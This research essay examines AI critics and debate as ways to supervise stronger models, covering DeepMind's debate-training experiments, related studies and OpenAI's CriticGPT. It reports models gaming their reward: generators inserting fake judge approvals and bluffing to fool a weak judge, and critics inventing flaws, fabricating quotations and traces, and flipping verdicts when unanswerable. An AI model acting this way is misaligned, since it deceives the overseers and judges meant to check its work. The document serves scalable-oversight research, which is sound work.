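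The two rewards agree when false objections don't persuade the judge (v = 0), since only real flaws then earn reward. When false objections do have some effect, the rewards can still agree on which flaw to report in a wrong answer, provided the real flaw is the most convincing thing the critic could mention. But they conflict on correct answers, so a critic's comments on correct answers are the best evidence of which reward it was trained on.

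An opponent who exposes false claims can make them less convincing, which lowers v. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training two debaters against each other raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a single model to convince the judge without an opponent did not produce a similar gain.

### Training against a weaker judge

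Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the r and 1 − r payoff in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. The task was competition mathematics, so the researchers knew the right answers, but in the debate runs they used them only to measure results.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic, with different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so the experiment imitates a future in which developers use older, weaker models to supervise newer ones. The generator and critic could reason privately, but the judge saw only their final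 text and voted eight times on each answer. Critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward for exceeding the limit.

The researchers also trained a generator on the judge's votes without any critic, and another on the true answers. They tracked each generator's accuracy and how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They measured that match with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. The coefficient reveals failures that the verdicts' accuracy can hide. If 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts all of those plus 20 of the 25 wrong ones, its verdicts are 80% accurate but the coefficient is only 0.40.

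| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell and the judge became steadily less reliable |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held and the judge stayed reliable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. It wrote in an authoritative tone, called problems faulty, and inserted fake remarks from the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its answers contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator mostly did not develop these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem faulty.

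Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than the two extra points. Developers who have no true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there, so they need a method that doesn't ruin the model if training continues.

The evidence is limited to three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with true answers. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the delay before the judge became unreliable.

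### Right answers under attack

The debate runs also tested whether a critic follows its instructions or its reward. In most runs, the prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, report only errors that changed the final answer, and regard misleading the judge as a failure. In one run, the prompt instead asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution and told the critic never to suggest that the solution was correct.

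Both prompts led to the same behaviour. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but late in training it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. It also learned to nitpick the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number should be real or complex. A nitpick rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but even one vote in eight earns a reward of 0.125, and a failed objection has no penalty. This behaviour would have been easier to predict from the reward than from the instructions.

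One published critique uses the language of the honest prompt to make a false accusation. The problem asks when three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and the generator correctly answers 64 and 1/4. The critic alleges a "single, outcome-changing error" in how the generator treated the case where the first term is zero. But the generator had checked that case separately and rightly ruled it out. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

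An inability to recognise right answers probably does not explain such attacks. Kenton and colleagues separately trained a critic to say whether solutions were correct, rewarding it for matching the true answers, and it learned to do so reasonably well. The model could therefore learn the distinction, although the debating critic may not have learned it. They trained another critic on the informing reward, which it received when the judge reached the true verdict. That critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge tended not to change its verdict.

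The errors also depended on the judge. The researchers weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs. It made up quotations, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. The reward formula had not changed, but fabrication now increased the critic's reward because the judge could not check the mathematics. An observer who sees many hallucinated flaws might blame a badly designed reward formula when the cause was a judge that was easy to fool.

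In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic also learned to write much longer critiques, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, writing about the same experiments for DeepMind's alignment team, add that the generator's accuracy collapsed. Word limits prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake clearly.

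The conclusion that rewards override instructions comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, not a count of nitpicks and false claims, and the attacking prompt had only one run. Instructions can still survive training when following them doesn't reduce the reward. In another test, the researchers told the generator to give convincing wrong answers, and training largely removed this behaviour because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes. But when they told a critic facing the weakened judge to bring about the wrong verdict, inventing flaws if necessary, it kept inventing flaws throughout training because the judge kept accepting them.

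### How a misleading critic can improve the answers

The critic in these experiments was a poor reviewer, but it helped train a better generator. This can happen because reinforcement learning makes answers more likely when they receive more reward than the alternatives. The generator therefore learns from the difference between the votes for right answers and the votes for wrong ones, not from its total votes. The invented figures below show how a critic can change that difference.

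| | Votes for right answers | Votes for wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, and a judge that the generator can fool | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Critic that attacks everything, with a word limit | 75% | 35% | 40 points |
| Critic that attacks everything, with no limit | 4% | 2% | 2 points |

In the second row, false objections reduce the votes for right answers by 15 points. They do little harm to the generator's training, because real flaws are easier to attack and wrong answers lose far more votes, so the generator's best way to win is to write correct answers. In the third row, the critic wins so often that the judge's votes hardly depend on the answer, and the generator gains almost nothing by being right. This would explain why the same critic could improve training with a word limit and ruin it without one.

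Kenton and colleagues say they don't know exactly why the peak was higher. They hypothesise, similarly to the second row, that the generator kept learning mathematics instead of persuasion because the judge stayed reliable for longer.

The developers discard the critic after training, so only the generator's first answer matters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. They consider the method to be working correctly even when the critic lies, as long as the lies lead to better answers. On this view, the intended objective is a good generator, and a critic can serve it while making many false accusations. The same critic would be a bad choice for reviewing people's code. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still consider the shouting and exaggeration a serious drawback and hope to find better rules than a word limit.

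An experiment by the research group Arcadia Alignment raises doubts about whether the critic has to learn to win. The group sampled many answers and critiques from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected those that won the most support from a weaker judge, instead of training models. On programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's score alone led to worse answers, but showing the judge a critique corrected this. Answers were about as accurate with a random critique as with the most effective of ten. The group used only 28 questions for its main results, and its method can't detect small gains.

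In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that did not learn alongside the generator worked no better than having no critic, and the researchers conclude that training the two together is essential. The results may be compatible, because reinforcement learning optimises an answer much harder than choosing the best of a few samples does. With enough training, a generator could learn to fool a fixed critic and judge together, as it learned to fool the judge alone. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that optimising the critic may help only once that begins to happen.

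Kenton and colleagues also let the generator answer the critique before the judge voted. This made no difference with the full-strength judge, but the weakened judge stayed reliable for longer than with a critique alone. With the weakened judge, the generator also became almost as accurate as in a debate with the full-strength judge. However, it used its reply partly to write in capitals and make accusations of its own.

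### When false objections win

Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and had more trouble with the critic. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate problems from MATH, the competition problems used in *Critique-RL*. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn answers in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call an answer correct in the first and incorrect in the last, when the generator could no longer respond. This reversal is strong evidence that the critic's reports depended on what would win the debate rather than on what it had found.

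Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to how difficult the task was. The Qwen model could solve most of the MATH problems before training, and judging the answers was also nearly solved. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which made it artificially weak. DeepMind used more capable models and harder problems, and adjusted all of the model's parameters.

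The formula for the persuading reward suggests why an easy task might encourage false objections. If the judge already rejects nearly all wrong answers, an honest objection wins few extra votes, so w is close to 0 and the critic can increase its reward mainly through v. But neither team varied only the difficulty. Word limits may matter as much as difficulty, since DeepMind's own critic won almost every debate without them. Both teams found that a critic rewarded for persuasion tries to exploit the judge, but that the generator's answers can still improve.

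### Objections that a judge can check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts, without training any models. They told critics to agree or disagree with answers to programming problems and to visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and warned them that they would lose if they disagreed with an answer the judge found correct. They compared the judge's verdicts with those it gave after hearing only the generator defend its answer, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

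The table shows the results for the five pairs of models. The two rejection rates and the criterion c are calculated from the published error counts.

| Critic and judge | Wrong answers the critic rejected | Right answers the critic rejected | Critic's c | Change in the judge's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 78% | 1% | 0.73 | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 49% | 3% | 0.97 | +15.7 points |
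| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 73% | 5% | 0.53 | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 47% | 4% | 0.89 | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 63% | 16% | 0.33 | −0.2 points |

The last two changes were not statistically significant, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. All five critics had a positive criterion, so they missed flaws more readily than they invented them. The critics in DeepMind's experiment moved in the opposite direction as they learned to win. This contrast is only suggestive because the models and tasks differed, but it is what we would expect from the two reporting thresholds.

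Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. It must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check its claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the last two. Because they tested only five pairs, the researchers present this as a hypothesis. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems and again found that debate helped only when the judge was capable enough.

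When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own verification in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Without checking, a judge can reject a correct objection. In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic correctly said that the program failed on 0, but the judge dismissed the objection by describing a special case for 0 that was not in the code.

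Critics also made up evidence. One traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that updated a variable, and reported that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the generator pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Critics made up evidence much less often on the logic puzzles, where a false rule is easy to test against the worked examples. A false trace of a program can seem plausible to a judge that doesn't run the code.

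Elasky and colleagues therefore propose rewarding critics for objections that someone could prove false, such as a claim that the program fails on a specific input, rather than for disagreement in general. Critics should also be free to agree, and judges should be free to decide that neither side has supported its claim. In the formula, an objection that the judge can test should lower v, bringing persuasion closer to information.

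The researchers have not trained a critic this way, and *Honesty Is a Race* suggests that the rewards for proof and approval would need careful balancing. Checking would not eliminate nitpicks, because some are easy to confirm, such as the objection that a problem never says whether its numbers are real or complex. The reward would also have to depend on whether the objection changes the answer.

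## What CriticGPT's errors say about critics trained on human ratings

Human contractors rated critiques, and CriticGPT's reward was a prediction of their ratings. OpenAI published the work in June 2024, so CriticGPT is far behind today's models, but McAleese and colleagues describe its training and errors in enough detail to test specific guesses about what it learned to optimise.

### Planting bugs and rating critiques

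Contractors made most of the programs in the training data by adding a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had caught it in code review, then ran an existing critic on the program three times to check that the critic missed the bug at least once. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this check, but the check made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and researchers to find.

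The check mainly removes bugs that the existing critic nearly always catches. If that critic catches a bug with probability h, the chance that it misses the bug at least once in three attempts is 1 − h³. This is 88% when h is 0.5, 27% when h is 0.9 and 3% when h is 0.99. The existing critic was ChatGPT for much of the data and an early CriticGPT for much of the rest. The planted bugs were therefore skewed towards those that earlier critics were more likely to miss, and were not a random sample of ChatGPT's own mistakes.

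McAleese and colleagues planted bugs because critiques of ordinary answers are hard to rate reliably. Many ordinary answers have no serious flaw, and when one does, a contractor may not notice that a critique has missed it. Contractors may also be unable to check an obscure claim, or may prefer a critique for its style. A contractor who has just planted a bug knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention.

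The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The form asked for answers on a scale from 1 to 7 to these questions:

- Did the critique point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem (a hallucinated flaw)?
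- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the other critiques?

The reward model learned to predict only contractors' overall rankings of critiques. OpenAI told them to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, but let them decide how much each quality counted. So whenever they ranked a critique that caught the bug but also reported a nonexistent one against a critique that did neither, they implicitly decided how much a false alarm should count.

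OpenAI also trained the reward model on many ordinary ChatGPT ratings, so it may reward some of what people like in answers generally. OpenAI then used an algorithm called PPO to train the critic, a GPT-4 model, to score highly on this reward model.

### Four candidate objectives

At least four objectives could have earned a high reward in this training:

- **Report real, serious flaws.** This is roughly what OpenAI intended.
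- **Win high ratings.** The critic would report whatever makes a contractor, or the reward model, prefer its critique.
- **Report flaws like the planted ones.** The critic would look for the kinds of bug that contractors tend to plant and neglect others.
- **Make more claims.** A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the planted bug.

For a typical program in the training data, a critique that named the planted bug served all of the first three objectives. Making more claims also helped, because McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Only the critic's errors can show where the objectives differ.

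The researchers tested CriticGPT on two sets of programs. One had planted bugs that they had kept out of training. The other had natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating work. The natural bugs were less severe on average and easier for people to find. Both sets contain only programs with known bugs, so we can't calculate CriticGPT's d' or criterion.

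### Fewer claims after training

Reinforcement learning alone made the critic more conservative. It had much higher precision than ChatGPT prompted to write critiques, but lower recall, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues think this was partly caution and partly because CriticGPT was trained with less computing power. They also trained a version of ChatGPT with an amount of computing power closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that version, so training on critiques seems to have made it more able as well as more careful.

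If the critic had learned to make more claims, the change should have gone the other way. That would have been unsurprising, because people who compare answers usually favour the longer one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects several studies that found this preference, and notes that reward models can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The instruction to value concise critiques and the form's question about conciseness probably counteracted this preference here.

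The caution is also indirect evidence about the raters. Suppose they notice a share s of false alarms and credit the others as real flaws. With the prices for the 10-minute bug, a comment that is certainly false then earns the critic an average of

10(1 − s) − 3s − 1,

which is positive whenever s is below 9/13, or 69%. A critic whose raters noticed fewer false alarms than that would gain by alleging flaws everywhere, much as DeepMind's debating critic did. The prices are only illustrative, and contractors ranked whole critiques instead of pricing each comment. But since CriticGPT became more careful, its raters probably either noticed most false alarms or gave little credit for additional complaints.

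### Evidence that it looked for real flaws

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that, on natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons. In the paper's summary, the figure is 62.8% for comparisons with critiques by other contractors. These human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent around fifty minutes on each program.

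These preferences are weaker evidence than they seem, because CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that raters prefer overall, and these raters came from the same pool of contractors who supplied the training ratings. CriticGPT might have done just as well on this measure if it had learned to impress them without finding more flaws. However, the raters saw a description of the known bug, which would have made it harder to impress them with a critique that missed it.

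The counts of false and trivial complaints are more informative. CriticGPT's critiques contained nitpicks and hallucinated flaws less often than ChatGPT's, but much more often than the contractors'. The comparison with ChatGPT supports the idea that CriticGPT's objective is to report real flaws. The comparison with the contractors is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because the form records only whether a critique has at least one false or trivial complaint, and longer critiques have more chances to include one. If 15% of comments are spurious, a critique with four comments has a 48% chance of containing a spurious one, compared with 15% for a critique with one comment. In the training data, model critiques averaged about 310 tokens and human ones about 126. Some of the gap must therefore come from length, though we can't tell how much without data on individual comments.

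A better test puts the critic in conditions unlike its training. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic alleged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques and gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

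This makes it unlikely that CriticGPT had learned only to recognise bugs that contractors plant in Python. The difference between 24% and 6% may overstate its accuracy, since contractors who had just read about a supposed flaw may have been more inclined to find fault. The other 76% of the flaws it reported did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so many of them must have been false or minor, unless the contractors wrongly dismissed them.

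The published sample critiques are harder to reconcile with an objective of reporting serious flaws. One concerns a function that should open files only inside the directory `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly reports that checking whether a path starts with that name is insecure, because someone could give another directory a similar name. But it also reports that printing an error message could expose internal details and that the way the program catches errors could lead to "undefined behavior or security risks". All three samples end with nearly the same statement that the issues must be addressed, which identifies no further flaw.

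McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic sometimes overstates severity. A critic that optimises for impressing raters might do this, but so might one that had only learned from its examples. The planted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones, so strong language would usually have been accurate in training. The sample questions also come from a study of insecure code, where security warnings are to be expected. Three samples are too few to choose between these explanations.

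### Flaws that contractors rarely planted

A remark in the paper's appendix is the most direct evidence that the critic learned a different objective from the intended one. Relative to ChatGPT, the critic without search did better on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues explain that it had learned not to report many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs.

The comparison is imperfect because the measure for planted bugs was whether the critique mentioned a specific bug, while the measure for natural bugs was whether it missed anything clear and severe. The researchers' explanation is still plausible, since the reward model would have had few examples showing that the rarer errors mattered.

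However, a critic whose objective is to report every real flaw could also omit the rare types. Suppose that 20% of training programs had one type of bug and 2% had another, and that a suspicious line multiplies the odds of either by ten. The line raises the probability of the common bug to 71%, but that of the rare one to only 17%. With a reporting threshold of 4/13, or 31%, the critic would report the common bug and not the rare one, although its objective gives both equal weight. If the second type is much more common in real code, the critic's estimate of its frequency is out of date, but the critic's objective may be the intended one.

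Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that learn from planted errors can recognise natural ones in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by a note that it was a mistake and then the correct step. The researchers then gave the models partial solutions ending in either a planted error or an error made by a model trained only on correct solutions.

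| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The natural errors were of a familiar kind. For multiplication, the program that planted errors could reproduce at least 95% of each model's natural errors digit for digit. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context, and that the models had not learned to recognise them there. A list of bug types may therefore be too coarse to show whether planted bugs resemble natural ones. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and learned by imitation to correct their own work, so the results show that this failure is possible, but not that CriticGPT had it to the same degree.

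McAleese and colleagues suggested that models trained to plant bugs might produce more natural ones than contractors do. A later experiment suggests that having a model plant bugs is not enough to make them natural. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to introduce bugs into real software. Most of these bugs were either mistakes in tracking a program's state or accidental changes to shared data. They then told the agent to add a new feature, and kept the cases where it unintentionally broke an existing test. These unintentional bugs were spread more evenly across types, much like bugs from real projects. But the changes that introduced them were unnaturally large, affecting 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the real bugs in a standard test set.

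Planted bugs can also be easier to find than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve models to review 42 hardware designs, each with a real bug in one version and a mechanically planted bug in another. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. They rejected the correct version of each design about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%), so a change in how readily they reported bugs doesn't explain the difference. Mahmud suggests that swapping one operator leaves a visible oddity, whereas a model's own bug is in code that looks right throughout.

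The planted bugs in the CriticGPT study were harder than natural ones because contractors discarded the easy ones. A critic's recall on planted bugs can therefore overestimate or underestimate its recall on natural bugs, depending on how people chose the planted ones.

CriticGPT's objective isn't to find only flaws like the planted ones, because CriticGPT outperformed the comparable ChatGPT on natural bugs and found problems in answers that weren't code. The evidence fits well with a weaker version, in which the critic favours the types of flaw that contractors often planted. But the published data can't distinguish that preference from an impartial search for real flaws based on outdated expectations.

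### What the raters could check

A critic can win high ratings without finding real flaws if raters can't verify what it reports. The contractors who rated critiques agreed with one another most often about whether a critique mentioned a specified bug, and less often about nitpicks and comprehensiveness. For low-rated ChatGPT answers with no reference bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

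McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of unmodified answers. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, according to evaluations by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that the contractors' disagreements produced a worse reward model.

The reward was therefore probably most reliable for the bug the contractor already knew about, and less reliable for every other comment in the critique. Those other comments can be hard to check. In one published sample, CriticGPT reports that an encryption program uses a library name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and that the program discards a tag meant to reveal whether someone has altered the message. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but don't say which. A contractor who doesn't know the library well would have to judge by how convincing each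 comment sounds.

If most raters make the same mistake, such as trusting any warning about security, a critic can get higher ratings by exploiting it. Unrelated mistakes make raters disagree, but they mostly cancel out over many ratings, so they weaken the training signal without teaching the critic to mislead. Agreement rates can't show which kind of mistake raters are making, because raters who share a false belief agree with each other.

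There is good evidence that training on human ratings can have this effect on generators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often models' answers to questions and programming tasks were correct, and how often people judged them correct. Training on human feedback raised approval by more than any gain in correctness justified. A similar test of CriticGPT would need a reliable way to determine whether each of its claims was correct, including those that contractors had accepted.

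The reward model may also have had biases that the raters did not share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured vague answers and jargon more than people did. CriticGPT's warnings of "undefined behavior" and unspecified "vulnerabilities" could result from such a bias, although ChatGPT might have written the same warnings before any training as a critic.

The scores from CriticGPT's reward model partly reflected real flaws. When the researchers prioritised tasks whose critiques had high scores, contractors were more likely to find a problem and less likely to encounter a hallucinated one. A critic optimising for high scores would therefore have made many of the same reports as one optimising for finding real flaws.

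### Searching for a longer critique

The version that OpenAI calls CriticGPT was not the cautious critic by itself. McAleese and colleagues added a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which generates many critiques and selects one. CriticGPT writes each comment under a quoted passage from the program, called a highlight, and the procedure exploits this format:

1. It writes the symbol that opens a highlight, so that the critic has to quote a passage and comment on it, and samples four continuations.
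2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. It removes the marker that ends each critique, along with the last paragraph if that has no highlight. It then opens a new highlight and samples four continuations of each, making eight longer critiques.
4. It keeps the best two of the eight and repeats the third step, until it has completed four rounds.
5. The four rounds have produced 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. From all of these, including the short ones from early rounds, it selects the critique with the highest value of

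reward score + m × number of highlights.

The operator chooses m, the bonus added to a critique's reward score for each highlight. Suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and two highlights, and another has a score of 1.4 and five highlights. Their totals are 2.0 + 2m and 1.4 + 5m, so the longer critique wins when m is above 0.2.

The bonus changes the price of a false alarm without changing the critic's parameters. To see how, suppose that adding a comment changes the reward score by

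0.6p − 0.4(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the flaw is real, as far as the reward model can tell. Without a bonus, the comment raises the total when p is above 0.4. With m = 0.2, it does so when p is above 0.2, and with m = 0.4 even a comment that is almost certainly false raises it. An observer who didn't know about the search would infer three different prices from a single trained model.

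The search also forces the critic to begin a new comment when it would otherwise have stopped. The first round begins with a forced highlight too, so no critique can simply approve the program. The selection step can reject the extra comments, but CriticGPT may not have written some of its nitpicks and hallucinated flaws without the search.

McAleese and colleagues used four values of m, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four or five highlights. Larger values made the critiques more comprehensive but added false and trivial complaints. The main results, including the 62.8% preference, used the setting that averaged four highlights. A tendency to make more claims is therefore a poor description of what the weights had learned, although it was explicitly part of what the whole system optimised.

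CriticGPT's weights still mattered. When the researchers applied the same search and reward model to ChatGPT, its critiques averaged between four and seven highlights and became more comprehensive, but they never reached CriticGPT's highest precision. A deployed critic's objective can therefore lie partly in its weights and partly in the procedure that selects its output, and its errors alone do not show how much each contributes.

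Searching harder can also make a reward model's mistakes more damaging. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this problem as stronger selection continuing to raise the score after true quality has begun to fall. CriticGPT's search generally improved results on both planted and natural bugs, so 28 critiques do not seem to have been too many. But contractors judged that improvement, so a decline would be harder to detect if it came from mistakes the reward model had learned from them.

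The researchers did not know which value of m was best for improving ChatGPT's training data. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings and train a model separately at each setting, which was too expensive. So the intended objective also did not specify how heavily to penalise a false alarm. We can say that CriticGPT produced more false alarms at one setting than at another, but not that either setting departed from what OpenAI wanted.

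### What OpenAI did next

The main uncertainty is whether CriticGPT learned to find real flaws or to win ratings. Its caution after training counts against a crude strategy of bluffing, and its success outside code suggests that it often found real problems. But a critic that had learned to win ratings from fairly careful raters would also show both results. The published comparisons could distinguish the two explanations only if they included many cases in which the raters were confidently wrong.

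OpenAI's later code reviewer relies less on convincing someone who reads a short excerpt. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had influenced their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT reviewed short answers without access to other files, and its training focused on bugs that a comment could pin to one place. The newer reviewer can read a whole project and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved it further.

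The critic's use in real projects also provides evidence other than ratings. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. A programmer who changes code does more than express approval, but an AI tool often helps make the change, and the original code may already have been sound. Part of the critic's objective still comes from instructions outside its weights, which developers can keep with the project's code.

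## Why one error record fits several objectives, and which tests separate them

CriticGPT's errors fit both a critic that looks for real flaws and one that looks for high ratings. More errors of the same kind would not have shown which goal it had. A critic's reports depend on its goal, its beliefs (for example, about how common bugs are) and its ability to recognise a flaw, but an observer sees only the reports. If we assume a different goal, we can usually find different beliefs or abilities that would lead to the same reports.

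### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a goal from behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) surveys its use with language models, where developers often can't write down a reward for qualities such as helpfulness and have to learn one from data. Inverse decision theory, used earlier to infer the weight given to a false alarm, does something similar for yes-or-no decisions.

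Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behaviour reveals when we don't know how rational the agent is. They wrote about human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent:

1. Behaviour comes from a goal and a planner. The goal assigns a reward to each action in each situation. The planner turns the goal into actions, and it includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes.
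2. The observer sees only the behaviour. To be generous, suppose the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.
3. For every goal, some planner leads to exactly that behaviour. One such planner ignores the goal and simply produces the behaviour. So the behaviour rules out no goal.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Suppose we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Some absurd explanations are then among the simplest, because a program can construct them from the behaviour in a few lines.
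5. A reasonable explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

Several absurd explanations fit a critic's reports. The critic might have no goal and just produce them, its only goal might be to produce exactly these reports, or its goal might be to avoid exactly these reports while it always chooses the worst action for that goal. Reasonable explanations also have opposites that fit the same reports. "It tries to report real flaws and sometimes errs" is about as simple as "it tries not to report real flaws, but its planner turns every goal into its opposite".

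Armstrong and Mindermann prove the third and fourth steps, although the fourth assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. The fifth step is a conjecture, which they support by noting how much detail a full account of human biases would need and how often people disagree about which choices are irrational. The conjecture may be less secure for critics, because "report when the probability exceeds 4/13" is a very short planner. But such a rule fits a real critic only roughly, and an exact description would still have to list the exceptions.

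How much this result matters depends on why we want to know the goal. A machine meant to serve people's preferences could do great harm if it inferred the opposite preferences. Someone who only wants to predict a critic's reports doesn't have to choose between explanations that give the same predictions in every situation. However, a real error record covers only some situations, and explanations that give the same predictions there may give different ones for the next program.

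Armstrong and Mindermann think an observer may still be able to infer goals from behaviour, but only with assumptions that observation can't supply. These "normative assumptions" cover which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge one another's goals and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Developers also have evidence about a critic that nobody has about a person, because they know its training reward, can keep a copy from before training, and can rerun a case with one detail changed. *Honesty Is a Race* recovered the reward's threshold fairly closely from the critic's errors and a few facts about its training, assuming the critic followed a threshold rule. Knowing how a critic was trained also makes the mirror image unlikely, because training would have had to produce both a goal and a planner that consistently defeats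 it.

### Opposite prices from the same errors

A critic's beliefs about how common flaws are can reverse what its errors seem to imply. Critic B, from the earlier comparison, catches 60% of flawed programs and wrongly flags 7.6% of sound ones. Its d' is 1.68 and its criterion is 0.59, so evidence at its cut-off multiplies the odds of a flaw by about 2.7. Its reporting threshold q* therefore depends on the odds it started from.

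| Share of programs that B expects to be flawed | q* | Loss from a false alarm, relative to the gain from a catch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 27% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The hit and false-alarm rates are the same in every row. If B's decisions assume that half of all programs are flawed, these rates fit an objective under which missing two bugs is better than raising one false alarm. If they assume that a tenth are flawed, the rates fit an objective under which catching one more bug is worth three false alarms. An observer could therefore describe B as either very cautious or eager to complain.

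Counting the flawed programs in the test set doesn't solve this, because the critic's judgements may still reflect the share of flawed programs in its training data. Experimenters could instead give the critic the true share, but this works only if the critic uses it correctly.

### How models use a stated base rate

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this on a different judgement with the same two kinds of error. Six open-weight models, each tested before and after being trained as an assistant, judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. A sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%.

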